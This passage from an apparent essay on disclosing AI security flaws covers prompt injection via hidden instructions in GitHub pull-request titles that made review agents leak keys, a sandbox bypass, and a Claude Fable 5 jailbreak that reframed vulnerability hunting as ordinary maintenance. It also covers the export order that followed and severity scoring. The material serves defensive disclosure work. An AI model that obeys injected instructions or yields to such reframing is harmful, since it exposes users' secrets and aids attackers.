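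One of the flaws was in a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A reader who saw only the headline might have worried about Claude, but it was users of the AWS tool who needed to act. AWS had already named the right product in a security bulletin on 27 October, in which it told users to upgrade and thanked Yuval Elbar, the researcher who reported the flaw. The *Newsweek* article came out six days after Anthropic's stock-market debut at a valuation of about $2 trillion, when the company's name was especially likely to attract readers.

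Alt Security was more careful than the headline suggests. It publicly identified five flaws that had fixes, and gave only a rough total for the dozens it had reported privately, many of which still had no fix.

Sometimes the companies disagree about who is responsible. The security firm Ox argued that a design choice in MCP made thousands of servers vulnerable. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, collects the replies. Anthropic said the design was a secure default. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building AI applications, said each application's developer had to check untrusted input. The makers of another toolkit, FastMCP, said their product followed the MCP specification and had no vulnerability.

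Each reply may be defensible, but together they leave nobody responsible for the 7,374 vulnerable public servers that Ox said it had confirmed. A finder can publish without settling the dispute by naming in the headline the product that users would recognise on their own systems, then explaining what the makers of the standard, the toolkits and the applications could each change. For a shop's chatbot, that usually means naming the plugin when thousands of sites share the flaw, and the shop only when the fault is in its own settings.

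### Three bounties and no advisory

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that he could hijack Claude Code Security Review. This is an AI agent that checks proposed changes to software on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. He had hidden instructions in the title of a proposed change, and the agent followed them and posted the results where an attacker could read them.

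Anthropic asked whether the same method could expose access keys, and Guan showed that it could. In November the company raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, in the critical range, and paid him $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to try similar attacks on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Both were vulnerable. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first called the finding a known issue that it could not reproduce, but paid $500 in March 2026.

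None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on changes they trusted. The warning was useful to new users, but existing users had little reason to reread the documentation.

Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, he said, "those users may never know they are vulnerable". Automated scanners would not alert them, because scanners look for CVE numbers. Guan published his findings in April 2026, about six months after his first report, and named all three companies. The companies had not answered Lyons' questions. Guan's post and the press coverage therefore gave many users their first clear warning.

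The names mattered because users could protect themselves without waiting for the vendors. They could require a person to approve outsiders' changes before the agent read them, as Anthropic's documentation recommended, and remove any access keys the agent didn't need. These precautions were especially useful because the vendors' fixes were limited. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Anthropic had blocked one of its agent's tools and Google had added instructions to its agent's system prompt. GitHub classified the problem as a known design limitation.

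Guan argued that Anthropic should have allowed the agent only the tools it needed for a review. He believed the attack still worked in principle after the fix, though he had not tried to defeat the fix completely.

An advisory can tell users to take a precaution even when there is no patch. Anthropic had already written one and could have sent it to existing users. The companies could still argue that advisories are meant for flaws with a remedy, and that prompt injection has no complete one. The Next Web acknowledged that the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws.

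Naming three products can also lead users of other products to assume they are safe. Guan thought the same pattern probably applied to other agents that read untrusted text while holding access keys, including those that handle email or workplace chat. A finder who names the vendors they tested should therefore also describe the type of flaw, so that users of other products know to check for it.

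Guan made a second complaint in May, about the Claude Code feature that limits which sites the coding tool can contact. Another researcher had found that a setting meant to block all outside connections allowed all of them. That flaw did get a CVE number, but the record named a software library rather than Claude Code. Guan said most Claude Code users did not know the library existed, so the people at risk were not alerted even though the name was technically correct.

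Guan had found another way around the same feature. Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate and did not assign a CVE number or mention the flaw in its release notes. It told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*) that its staff had already found the flaw and shipped the fix on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. That is a good answer to any suggestion that Anthropic took credit for his work, but customers still running an older version had no notice that it was unsafe.

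According to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), Anthropic gained the authority to assign CVE numbers itself in July 2026. This removes one practical obstacle to issuing such notices, but Anthropic still has to decide that a flaw warrants a number and attach the number to a product that customers know they have.

### Publishing totals without names

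In 2025 the security firm Wiz searched GitHub for passwords and access keys that leading AI companies had accidentally exposed. SecurityWeek reported that Wiz started from the Forbes AI 50, a list of private AI companies, and found confirmed leaks at 65% of those with a GitHub presence. Some of the leaks could have exposed private models or training data.

Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* gave 65% as a share of all 50 companies. That can't be exactly right, because 65% of 50 is 32.5. The narrower description is more plausible.

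Wiz named LangChain and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and praised both for fixing their leaks quickly. Nearly half of Wiz's reports to companies either never reached them or got no answer. Press accounts of the survey do not name the companies that did not answer.

A customer choosing between AI suppliers would therefore have learned the names of two companies that behaved well after a leak, and nothing about the ones that ignored a warning. Wiz had good reason not to name a company whose keys still worked, because thieves would have gone looking for them. But the company that issued a key can often cancel it, so a finder who gets no answer from the key's owner can ask the issuer to cancel it, then name the owner once the key no longer works.

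Naming only the vendors that don't respond would correct this imbalance and give companies a reason to answer. It could also be unfair, because a vendor may not have seen the report. Eurostar said it had overlooked Pen Test Partners' first email, and Wiz could not deliver some of its reports. A finder should try several routes before concluding that a company is ignoring the report. Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator before it publishes. The published notice should list the contact attempts and their dates instead of just calling the vendor unresponsive.

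Leaving out a company's name does not guarantee anonymity. According to DIGIT, the smallest company with a leak had 14 members and no public code repositories on GitHub. Anyone could compare that description with the 50 names on the Forbes list. Similarly, Willison (2026) noted that the account of Anthropic's testing accidents in July 2026 described one unnamed victim as a security company that routinely installs and scans Python packages.

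A finder who has promised anonymity should round the numbers, leave out anything unusual and search for the remaining details to check whether they still make the company easy to identify. If they do, it may be better to ask the company for permission to name it. Partly hiding the name also casts suspicion on other companies. Customers of all 50 companies on the Forbes list might reasonably have wondered whether their own supplier had leaks, even if it had none.

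Totals are also hard to check. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compared the number of findings Anthropic claimed from its bug-hunting project with the number in its public ledger. Anthropic claimed 26,153, but only 2,736, or 10.5%, had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of the flaws, and Anthropic's records showed 245 as withdrawn. Outsiders had almost no way to judge how many of the other 23,417 findings were real.

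The ledger should make this easier over time. Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* that once it reveals a finding there, it will never remove the project's name, and that it leaves published errors visible as corrections. By 2 November the findings had 733 public identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories), though Anthropic notes that one finding can have both. Anyone can look up those records and see whether the software's maintainers agree, which would be impossible if the findings behind the total stayed anonymous.

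### Whether publicity changes what companies do

Finders often assume that companies improve their security when publicity costs them money. Telang and Wattal (2007) measured part of that cost in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They collected announcements of flaws from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT/CC, then compared each vendor's share price with the price predicted from the wider market's movement.

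On average, a vendor lost about 0.6% of its value when someone announced a flaw. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready. Smaller vendors and those in competitive markets also lost more. The larger loss without a patch gives vendors a reason to have a fix ready before publication, which is the aim of coordinated disclosure.

The figure doesn't apply directly to AI companies today. For a company worth $2 trillion, 0.6% would be $12 billion, an implausibly large loss from one more chatbot flaw. The study covered conventional software in a period when investors had seen far fewer such announcements. It also left out private companies, which have no daily share price. A fall in share price doesn't show that the vendor then spent more on security.

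Two experiments on spam come closer to testing how publicity affects behaviour. *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) describes one in which researchers published rankings, for some countries but not others, of the organisations that sent the most spam. When an organisation sends a lot of spam, it can mean that criminals have taken over its computers. Outgoing spam fell by about 16% in the countries with public rankings, relative to the rest.

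Because the team did not assign the rankings purely at random, other differences between the countries might explain some of that fall. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised experiment on 7,919 American organisations. The researchers compared each organisation's spam with that of others in its industry. They sent some organisations their results privately and published the results of others. Publication significantly reduced spam from organisations that had been sending a lot of it.

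These results are decent evidence that publicity can get the worst performers to improve. But spam is easy to count from outside, and a ranking can measure every company the same way each month. A finding about a chatbot is usually published once and covers only the product the researcher chose. The closest equivalent for AI would be a regular table of how long each major vendor took to answer reports and fix the flaws. That would also be much more useful to buyers than a few headlines about the companies that were tested.

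### Naming a product before it is fixed

Project Zero began publishing its early notices on 29 July 2025. Each lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis explained that many of the team's findings concern components such as chips and their drivers. The chip maker may produce a fix quickly, but phone users remain exposed until the phone maker adds it to an update. With an early notice, the phone maker knows to ask the chip maker what fix is coming.

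The first notices covered six flaws. According to The Record, two were in Microsoft's Windows, one was in a Dolby audio decoder and three were in what appeared to be an internal Google product.

Willis promised that the notices would contain nothing that materially helped an attacker find the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) had already argued in its public FAQ that attackers learn little from hearing that somebody has reported a vulnerability, because all complex software has them. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change.

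The argument is weakest for small products. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out that a stable open-source project might make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security. Someone who knows a fix is due can watch for it and work out the flaw before most users have updated.

AI has made it easier to work out an attack from small clues. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy submitted a fix to a web library, and within ten minutes someone was probing his own server for that flaw, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. An AI model also wrote him a working attack in under a minute from a vague description. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), he argues that such clues make embargoes less effective and that projects need to release fixes faster.

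His experience doesn't directly refute Project Zero, because the probes followed a public fix and the vague description revealed more than a product's name would. But it does show that searching can take much less effort than it did in 2019. A notice about Windows still leaves an attacker with a huge amount of code to search, while a notice about one company's chatbot might leave them with a few dozen entry points.

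Early naming also does less good for a chatbot. Willis conceded that it could bring "unwelcome noise" to vendors whose products nobody else builds on, since only they can fix the flaw. He accepted this because such vendors were a minority in Project Zero's reports. Most companies that simply run a chatbot would be vendors of this kind. A finder should therefore name early only when the flaw is in a model, plugin or other product that many companies build on, and when those companies could do something useful with the warning.

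After more than a year, the trial has produced little public evidence about the delay it was meant to shorten. As of 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports for 2026. For 46 of them, it listed the date when the first known user's device received protection as "Unknown". Under the deadlines already in place, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time by the day the trial began, so early naming could improve that figure only slightly.

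### Rivals, blame and future invitations

Naming the company can benefit the finder's employer as well as the public. In November 2026, the list kept by Google's Project Zero included 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines, and 33 of them were in Apple's products. Google and Apple compete in phones, so a suspicious reader could see the list as advertising for Google.

The rest of the page makes that harder to believe. It lists six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix. One was Samsung's and five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, including two that Project Zero had reported on 17 March. A finder who works for a competitor should be equally willing to publish embarrassing facts about their own employer.

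Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a finding that Anthropic's Claude Code agent on GitHub could expose secret keys when it read untrusted text. Users of that agent had good reason to want to know. But Microsoft also owns GitHub, which had paid Guan for reporting a similar flaw in its own agent and issued no advisory. When a company holds a rival to a higher standard, readers have reason to ask what it knows about its own products, even if its finding is true.

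Apple's 33 entries also show how easily a list of names can mislead buyers. Most concern software that handles images, and they came in batches, with nine on 30 October alone. This pattern shows that Project Zero was examining Apple's image software closely, but it isn't evidence that Apple's products are less secure than those of a company the team ignored.

A company can be blamed just because its product was the one tested, and the consequences sometimes go beyond a bad headline, as they did for Anthropic when the US government shut off Claude Fable 5. A finder can reduce this unfairness by naming every product they tested, including those where the attack failed, and saying how hard they tried on each. "We tested four chatbots and two failed" is much more informative than just naming the two. If the finder tested only one product, the report should say so near the top.

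Companies may also stop inviting tests if cooperation leads to bad publicity. A vendor that runs a bounty will receive more reports than one that threatens researchers, and could look less secure for that reason alone. Guan's case is weak evidence against this. Anthropic posted updated bounty rules in May 2026, the month after he published, so it was still paying outsiders after the coverage. Smaller companies with less need for outside testers might react differently.

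The fairest approach is to credit cooperative vendors alongside the criticism. A researcher can write in the first paragraph of a post that the company invited the test and fixed the flaw in two days. Withholding a cooperative company's name would also protect it, but its customers could not learn that it handles reports well.

### When the company strikes back

A named company may try to get the publication removed. On 6 September 2025 two hackers known as BobDaHacker and BobTheShoplifter published a post called "We Hacked Burger King". They wrote that flaws in the systems of Burger King's parent company, Restaurant Brands International (RBI), had let them reach every store in its chains, including Tim Hortons. They said they could also get into employees' accounts and listen to recorded conversations with drive-through customers.

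The hackers said they reported the flaws within an hour of finding them and kept no customer data. RBI apparently fixed everything the same day but never acknowledged the hackers' work, according to BeyondMachines. Cyble, an RBI contractor, then sent a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The hackers' post was offline within 24 hours according to PC Gamer, or in less than two days according to Security Boulevard's *Burger King’s ‘Very Bad’ Bugs Leaked Your Data, Claim Gagged Hackers* (2025).

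Cyble alleged that the post used the Burger King trademark without permission, promoted illegal activity, spread false information and damaged the company's reputation. None of these is a copyright claim, which is what the law's takedown procedure is for. Trademark law also generally lets people use a company's name to refer to it, because it would be very hard to criticise the company otherwise.

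Even a weak copyright notice can get material taken down, because a web host that removes it promptly keeps its legal protection against copyright claims. Complying is safer for the host than deciding who is right. The author can send a counter-notice, and the host can then generally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. But a counter-notice has to include the author's real name and address, so two hackers writing under pseudonyms would have had to identify themselves to the company whose systems they had described entering.

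RBI also threatened the pair with legal action, according to *Security Leaders Discuss Restaurant Brands International's Vulnerabilities* (Alger, 2025). A company in RBI's position may have a much stronger complaint about the break-in than about the article. The report within an hour and the quick fix both count in the hackers' favour, but neither gave them permission to enter. Publicly naming a company can make it more likely to pursue an objection it might otherwise drop.

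The takedown did little for RBI's reputation. The original post was still readable in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and the removal gave reporters a second story. The takedown did not protect customers either, because RBI had already fixed the flaws.

Finders can prepare for this kind of reply before they publish. They should save the correspondence and logs, keep a copy of the post outside the hosting service, and use the company's name in plain text without its logo. They can also send the company a draft and ask for corrections by a fixed date. A lawyer should read the draft if the finder entered a system without clear permission, because the post may amount to a written admission of unauthorized access.

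Researchers should never offer to leave out a company's name in return for money. Such an offer would make it very hard to rebut an accusation of blackmail, like the one Pen Test Partners reported receiving from Eurostar.

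## Severity claims, disclaimers and corrections

Most people who read about a flaw in a company's AI can't repeat the attack, so they have to rely on someone else's description of how serious it is. Officials often rely on the same descriptions. In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak ended with Anthropic switching off its two most advanced models for every customer.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

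Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had built the model on the more powerful Mythos 5 and added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, including those for help with hacking. According to teiss, a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

Tom's Hardware reported that researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government. The official said that before the Commerce Department acted, the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

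The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from both models. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute and got its first error at 9:59 p.m.

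According to teiss, officials saw a risk that foreign military intelligence could obtain the models, which would explain why they used export law. They relied on a 2018 act that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that their review was not required, according to S&P Global (2026).

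White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner doubted security was the real motive, because the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic and had weakened other export controls.

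Anthropic accepted that a jailbreak might exist but disputed its severity. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic said it reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could find without a jailbreak.

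Anthropic called the technique narrow, meaning that it unlocked only limited help in specific circumstances. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the company expected that someone eventually would. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

### Katie Moussouris's appraisal

Before the order, Anthropic had privately sent the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. By her account in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used existing code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then needed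 several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris thought the model had done what defenders need. She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making Fable 5 worse at repairing software, and that attackers would still have foreign and open-weight models. She had seen a similar problem with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that the rule accidentally covered vulnerability reporting. Moussouris spent years helping to renegotiate it.

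Her opinion deserves weight because she had read the paper. She also sat on an advisory committee of the department she was criticising, and she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the paper.

Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter calling such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so their letter is evidence about the models in general rather than about this jailbreak.

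The code that demonstrated an attack is the hardest part to dismiss. It may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris described, since one way to test a repair is to attack the program again. But the safeguards still failed at least once by the rules Anthropic published after the model's return. Under those rules, writing exploits is a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should refuse for now, even though security professionals do it legitimately.

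On the public evidence, the jailbreak was probably minor. The researchers' test code had flaws that people already knew about or had planted, and nobody has published an example of the technique giving an attacker something new. The government may have had other evidence that it hasn't released.

### The return and its cost

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

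The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which the company said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations of the technique. Anthropic also said government testers had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the original order is harder to justify.

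The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful to some of the people it was meant to protect. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris quotes Anthropic's admission that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed these flagged requests to a weaker model. Moussouris warns that every American developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

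Officials could learn very little about the danger from the word "jailbroken". They needed to know what the technique let an attacker do that other tools didn't. A finder who reports a jailbreak to a government should explain this in the first paragraph and say which other tools they tried for comparison.

### A scale for rating cyber jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to help developers and governments describe such risks consistently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Anthropic worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. A grader scores each jailbreak on four dimensions.

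| Dimension | What the grader asks | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does this take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? | 0 for no gain, up to 4 for expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work |
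| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | 0 if a trusted finder keeps it secret, full marks if it is public |

The sum determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. The grader can raise the initial level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but can't lower it.

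Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A severity rating therefore means little without the date and the comparison tools.

When rival models share a weakness, measuring against existing tools also means that each developer could call a jailbreak of its own model harmless because the other company's model gives the same help. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same ability. That was a good reason not to recall one model alone, but if every developer reasoned this way, the shared weakness could go unfixed.

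Publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe, and the discoverability score reflects this. A technique that scores zero while its finder keeps it confidential gets the maximum score once it is public. Before publishing, a finder can calculate the severity level for both cases.

The draft doesn't name an independent grader. People submit jailbreaks through Anthropic's open reporting channel "for our review", so the company can grade attacks on its own product. The rule against lowering a score doesn't stop a company from choosing a low one at the start, most easily by giving a zero for capability gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but would leave the grading to their proposed clearinghouse.

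Until a clearinghouse exists, finders could publish their own score for each dimension alongside the company's. Finders have an incentive to score high, but the comparison would still show where they and the company disagree. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 because it offered no new capability. Someone who believed the exploit code saved an expert real work would score the capability gain above zero, so the other three dimensions would count. The scale covers only hacking, not jailbreaks that produce biological or chemical weapons advice.

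### What disclaimers accomplish

Finders often add disclaimers to what they publish. Some give readers useful facts, while others mainly help the author look responsible.

| Disclaimer | What it asserts | Who can check it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content warning | Upsetting or dangerous material follows | Any reader | Lets readers choose whether to continue |
| "For research only" | The author doesn't want anyone to misuse the work | Nobody, since it concerns what readers will do later | Protects the author |
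| "Tested on this date" | The system behaved this way at that time | The vendor, and outsiders if the same version is still available | Informs readers |
| "No data kept" | The finder has deleted what they took | The vendor can check what left its systems, but usually not the deletion | Reduces harm if true |
| "Done under the company's policy" | The finder had permission | The company, and readers who can compare the policy with what the finder did | Informs readers if the company agrees, otherwise protects the author |
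| Statement of commercial interest | The finder could gain from the result | Readers, where ownership and customers are public | Helps readers judge possible bias |

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of earlier experiments. Warnings made people more anxious before they saw distressing material, but didn't make the material less upsetting or reliably lead people to avoid it. A short warning can still be courteous, but the experiments weren't about attackers and give no reason to think a warning would deter someone looking for a working jailbreak.

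A published test date needs the model's version beside it, as a private report does. Amazon's technique worked on Fable 5 in June, but by Anthropic's figures it would have failed more than 99% of the time once the new classifier was in place. By July, a reader who saw only "Fable 5 can be jailbroken this way" would have been misled.

A claim to have deleted data is more convincing if the finder says when they deleted it and what the vendor's logs confirm.

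A disclaimer can't make access authorised, because permission must come from someone entitled to give it and must cover the test at the time it happens. A later statement such as "we acted in good faith" may be useful evidence of a finder's motives, but it is also the finder's judgement of their own conduct. For example, CodeWall claimed that a disclosure policy had authorised its attack on McKinsey.

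A disclaimer such as "do not misuse this" does not stop readers from using a working attack method published with it, and they may keep a copy of the method after the author deletes the post. If the method is too dangerous for readers to use, the author should leave it out.

### Wiz, Snowflake and GitHub

On 17 August 2026 Wiz announced that Red Agent, its AI security tester, had got into the internal project-tracking system of the data company Snowflake. The agent exploited a mistake in an automated script in one of Snowflake's public code repositories on GitHub. Wiz had reported the flaw on 23 June, and Snowflake fixed it the same day.

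In the announcement, *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira*, Nagli (2026) included two of the disclaimers in the table, saying that Wiz had done the research through Snowflake's disclosure programme on HackerOne and had securely deleted the data it accessed. Snowflake supported the first claim by thanking Wiz for reporting the flaw through that programme. It also said it had found "no evidence of unauthorized access". Wiz had used a credential it took from Snowflake, so that statement makes sense only if Snowflake regarded Wiz's access as authorised.

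Wiz got into trouble for its original headline, which blamed the flaw on "an AI-Generated GitHub Copilot 'Autofix'", a feature of GitHub's AI coding assistant that suggests fixes. Nagli wrote that a change co-authored by Copilot had introduced the flaw five days before Red Agent found it.

The evidence was a label in the project's history that listed Copilot as a co-author. The Hacker News examined the separate edits behind that label and found that Copilot had edited a different file. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* reports that the unsafe edit dated from August 2025 and that GitHub's records attributed it to a Snowflake engineer. The software combined the edits into one when they were added to the main version of the code in June 2026, and it kept the co-author label for the combined edit.

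After its own review, GitHub rejected Wiz's account. It said a person had written the contributions that led to the flaw, and that Copilot Autofix had not contributed to or reviewed them.

Wiz added a note to its post about six hours after the listed publication time. Wiz now said that Copilot was a co-author and had checked the combined change without noticing the flaw, but that it was "unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." It also changed the headline to refer to a flaw in a "GitHub Copilot–Assisted PR", meaning a proposed change that Copilot had contributed to.

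Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told ITPro that the lines that caused the vulnerability "were not created by copilot" (*Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*). He maintained that Copilot had contributed code elsewhere in the change, and that an AI scanner in GitHub Advanced Security had examined the faulty lines and missed the problem.

Wiz's and GitHub's statements about whether GitHub's AI had reviewed the code could both be true if a tool other than Copilot Autofix did the scan. Luttwak named GitHub Advanced Security, whereas GitHub's denial, as reported, concerned Copilot Autofix. The Next Web concluded that the two companies couldn't both be right. GitHub has the logs that could settle the question.

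The error had already reached other publications. The Register first reported that an AI had broken the code, then changed its headline to say that an AI had failed to detect the flaw. In its correction, it said it "won't be trusting Wiz for a very long time". The new headline followed Wiz's revised account, part of which GitHub also disputed. The OECD monitor's entry also states as fact that Copilot Autofix failed to detect the flaw, and the monitor's usual disclaimers don't correct the claim.

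Google owns Wiz and competes with GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Wiz may have honestly misread the label, but it should have been especially careful before blaming a rival's product in a headline.

In the first version, Wiz also claimed that Red Agent had found and exploited the flaw "all without human intervention", which deserves more scrutiny than it received. In describing the attack, Wiz wrote that "We crafted" the text that triggered it and referred to "our first attempt", though elsewhere it credited the agent with correcting that attempt. Wiz may have used "we" loosely to mean the software, but a company selling an autonomous agent should say exactly which steps people carried out.

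The main finding still stands. Snowflake confirmed that it had received the report and fixed the flaw, and said its investigation had found no unauthorised access. Outsiders can't check how much the agent reached, because neither Snowflake's audit logs nor the permissions on the stolen credential are public.

### What a good correction contains

Wiz deserves credit for adding a timed note on the day of publication and changing the headline. But the note left readers unsure whether the original claim was wrong or only unproven, and Luttwak's clearer answer appeared in someone else's article. After Luttwak's statement, Wiz could have put something like this at the top of its post:

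> Correction, 17 August, updated 20 August: We wrongly reported that GitHub Copilot wrote the code that caused this flaw. We relied on a co-author label that covered several edits, but the faulty edit is attributed in the project's history to a Snowflake engineer. We don't know whether the engineer used another AI tool. GitHub disputes our statement that Copilot checked the change. The flaw and the date of its repair are not in dispute.

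The second date is invented, but the rest uses facts that were available within days. Repeating the old claim helps people who read the first version know what to disregard. Explaining the cause helps other researchers avoid the same mistake, in this case by checking the individual edits instead of trusting the label.

The author should also revise any conclusions that depended on the error. In its first version, Wiz advised companies to check AI-generated code as strictly as code written by people. A flaw attributed to an engineer isn't evidence for that advice, though the advice may still be good. Summaries for search engines and social media need revising too, since many people read nothing else.

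Companies that respond to a finding should follow the same rules. On the night of the Fable 5 order, Willison copied a passage in which Anthropic wrote that it had "reviewed the report". The statement now refers to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". The change matters because Anthropic's argument depended partly on whether it had seen the government's evidence. The newer wording is more careful, but the page still has its original date and no note of the edit.

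A correction on the finder's own site won't reach everyone who saw the claim elsewhere. The finder should send it to the company they wrongly blamed, the journalists they briefed and any incident database that lists the case. If the error made the flaw sound more dangerous than it was, they should also contact any officials who received the original report, since those officials may be deciding whether to restrict the product.
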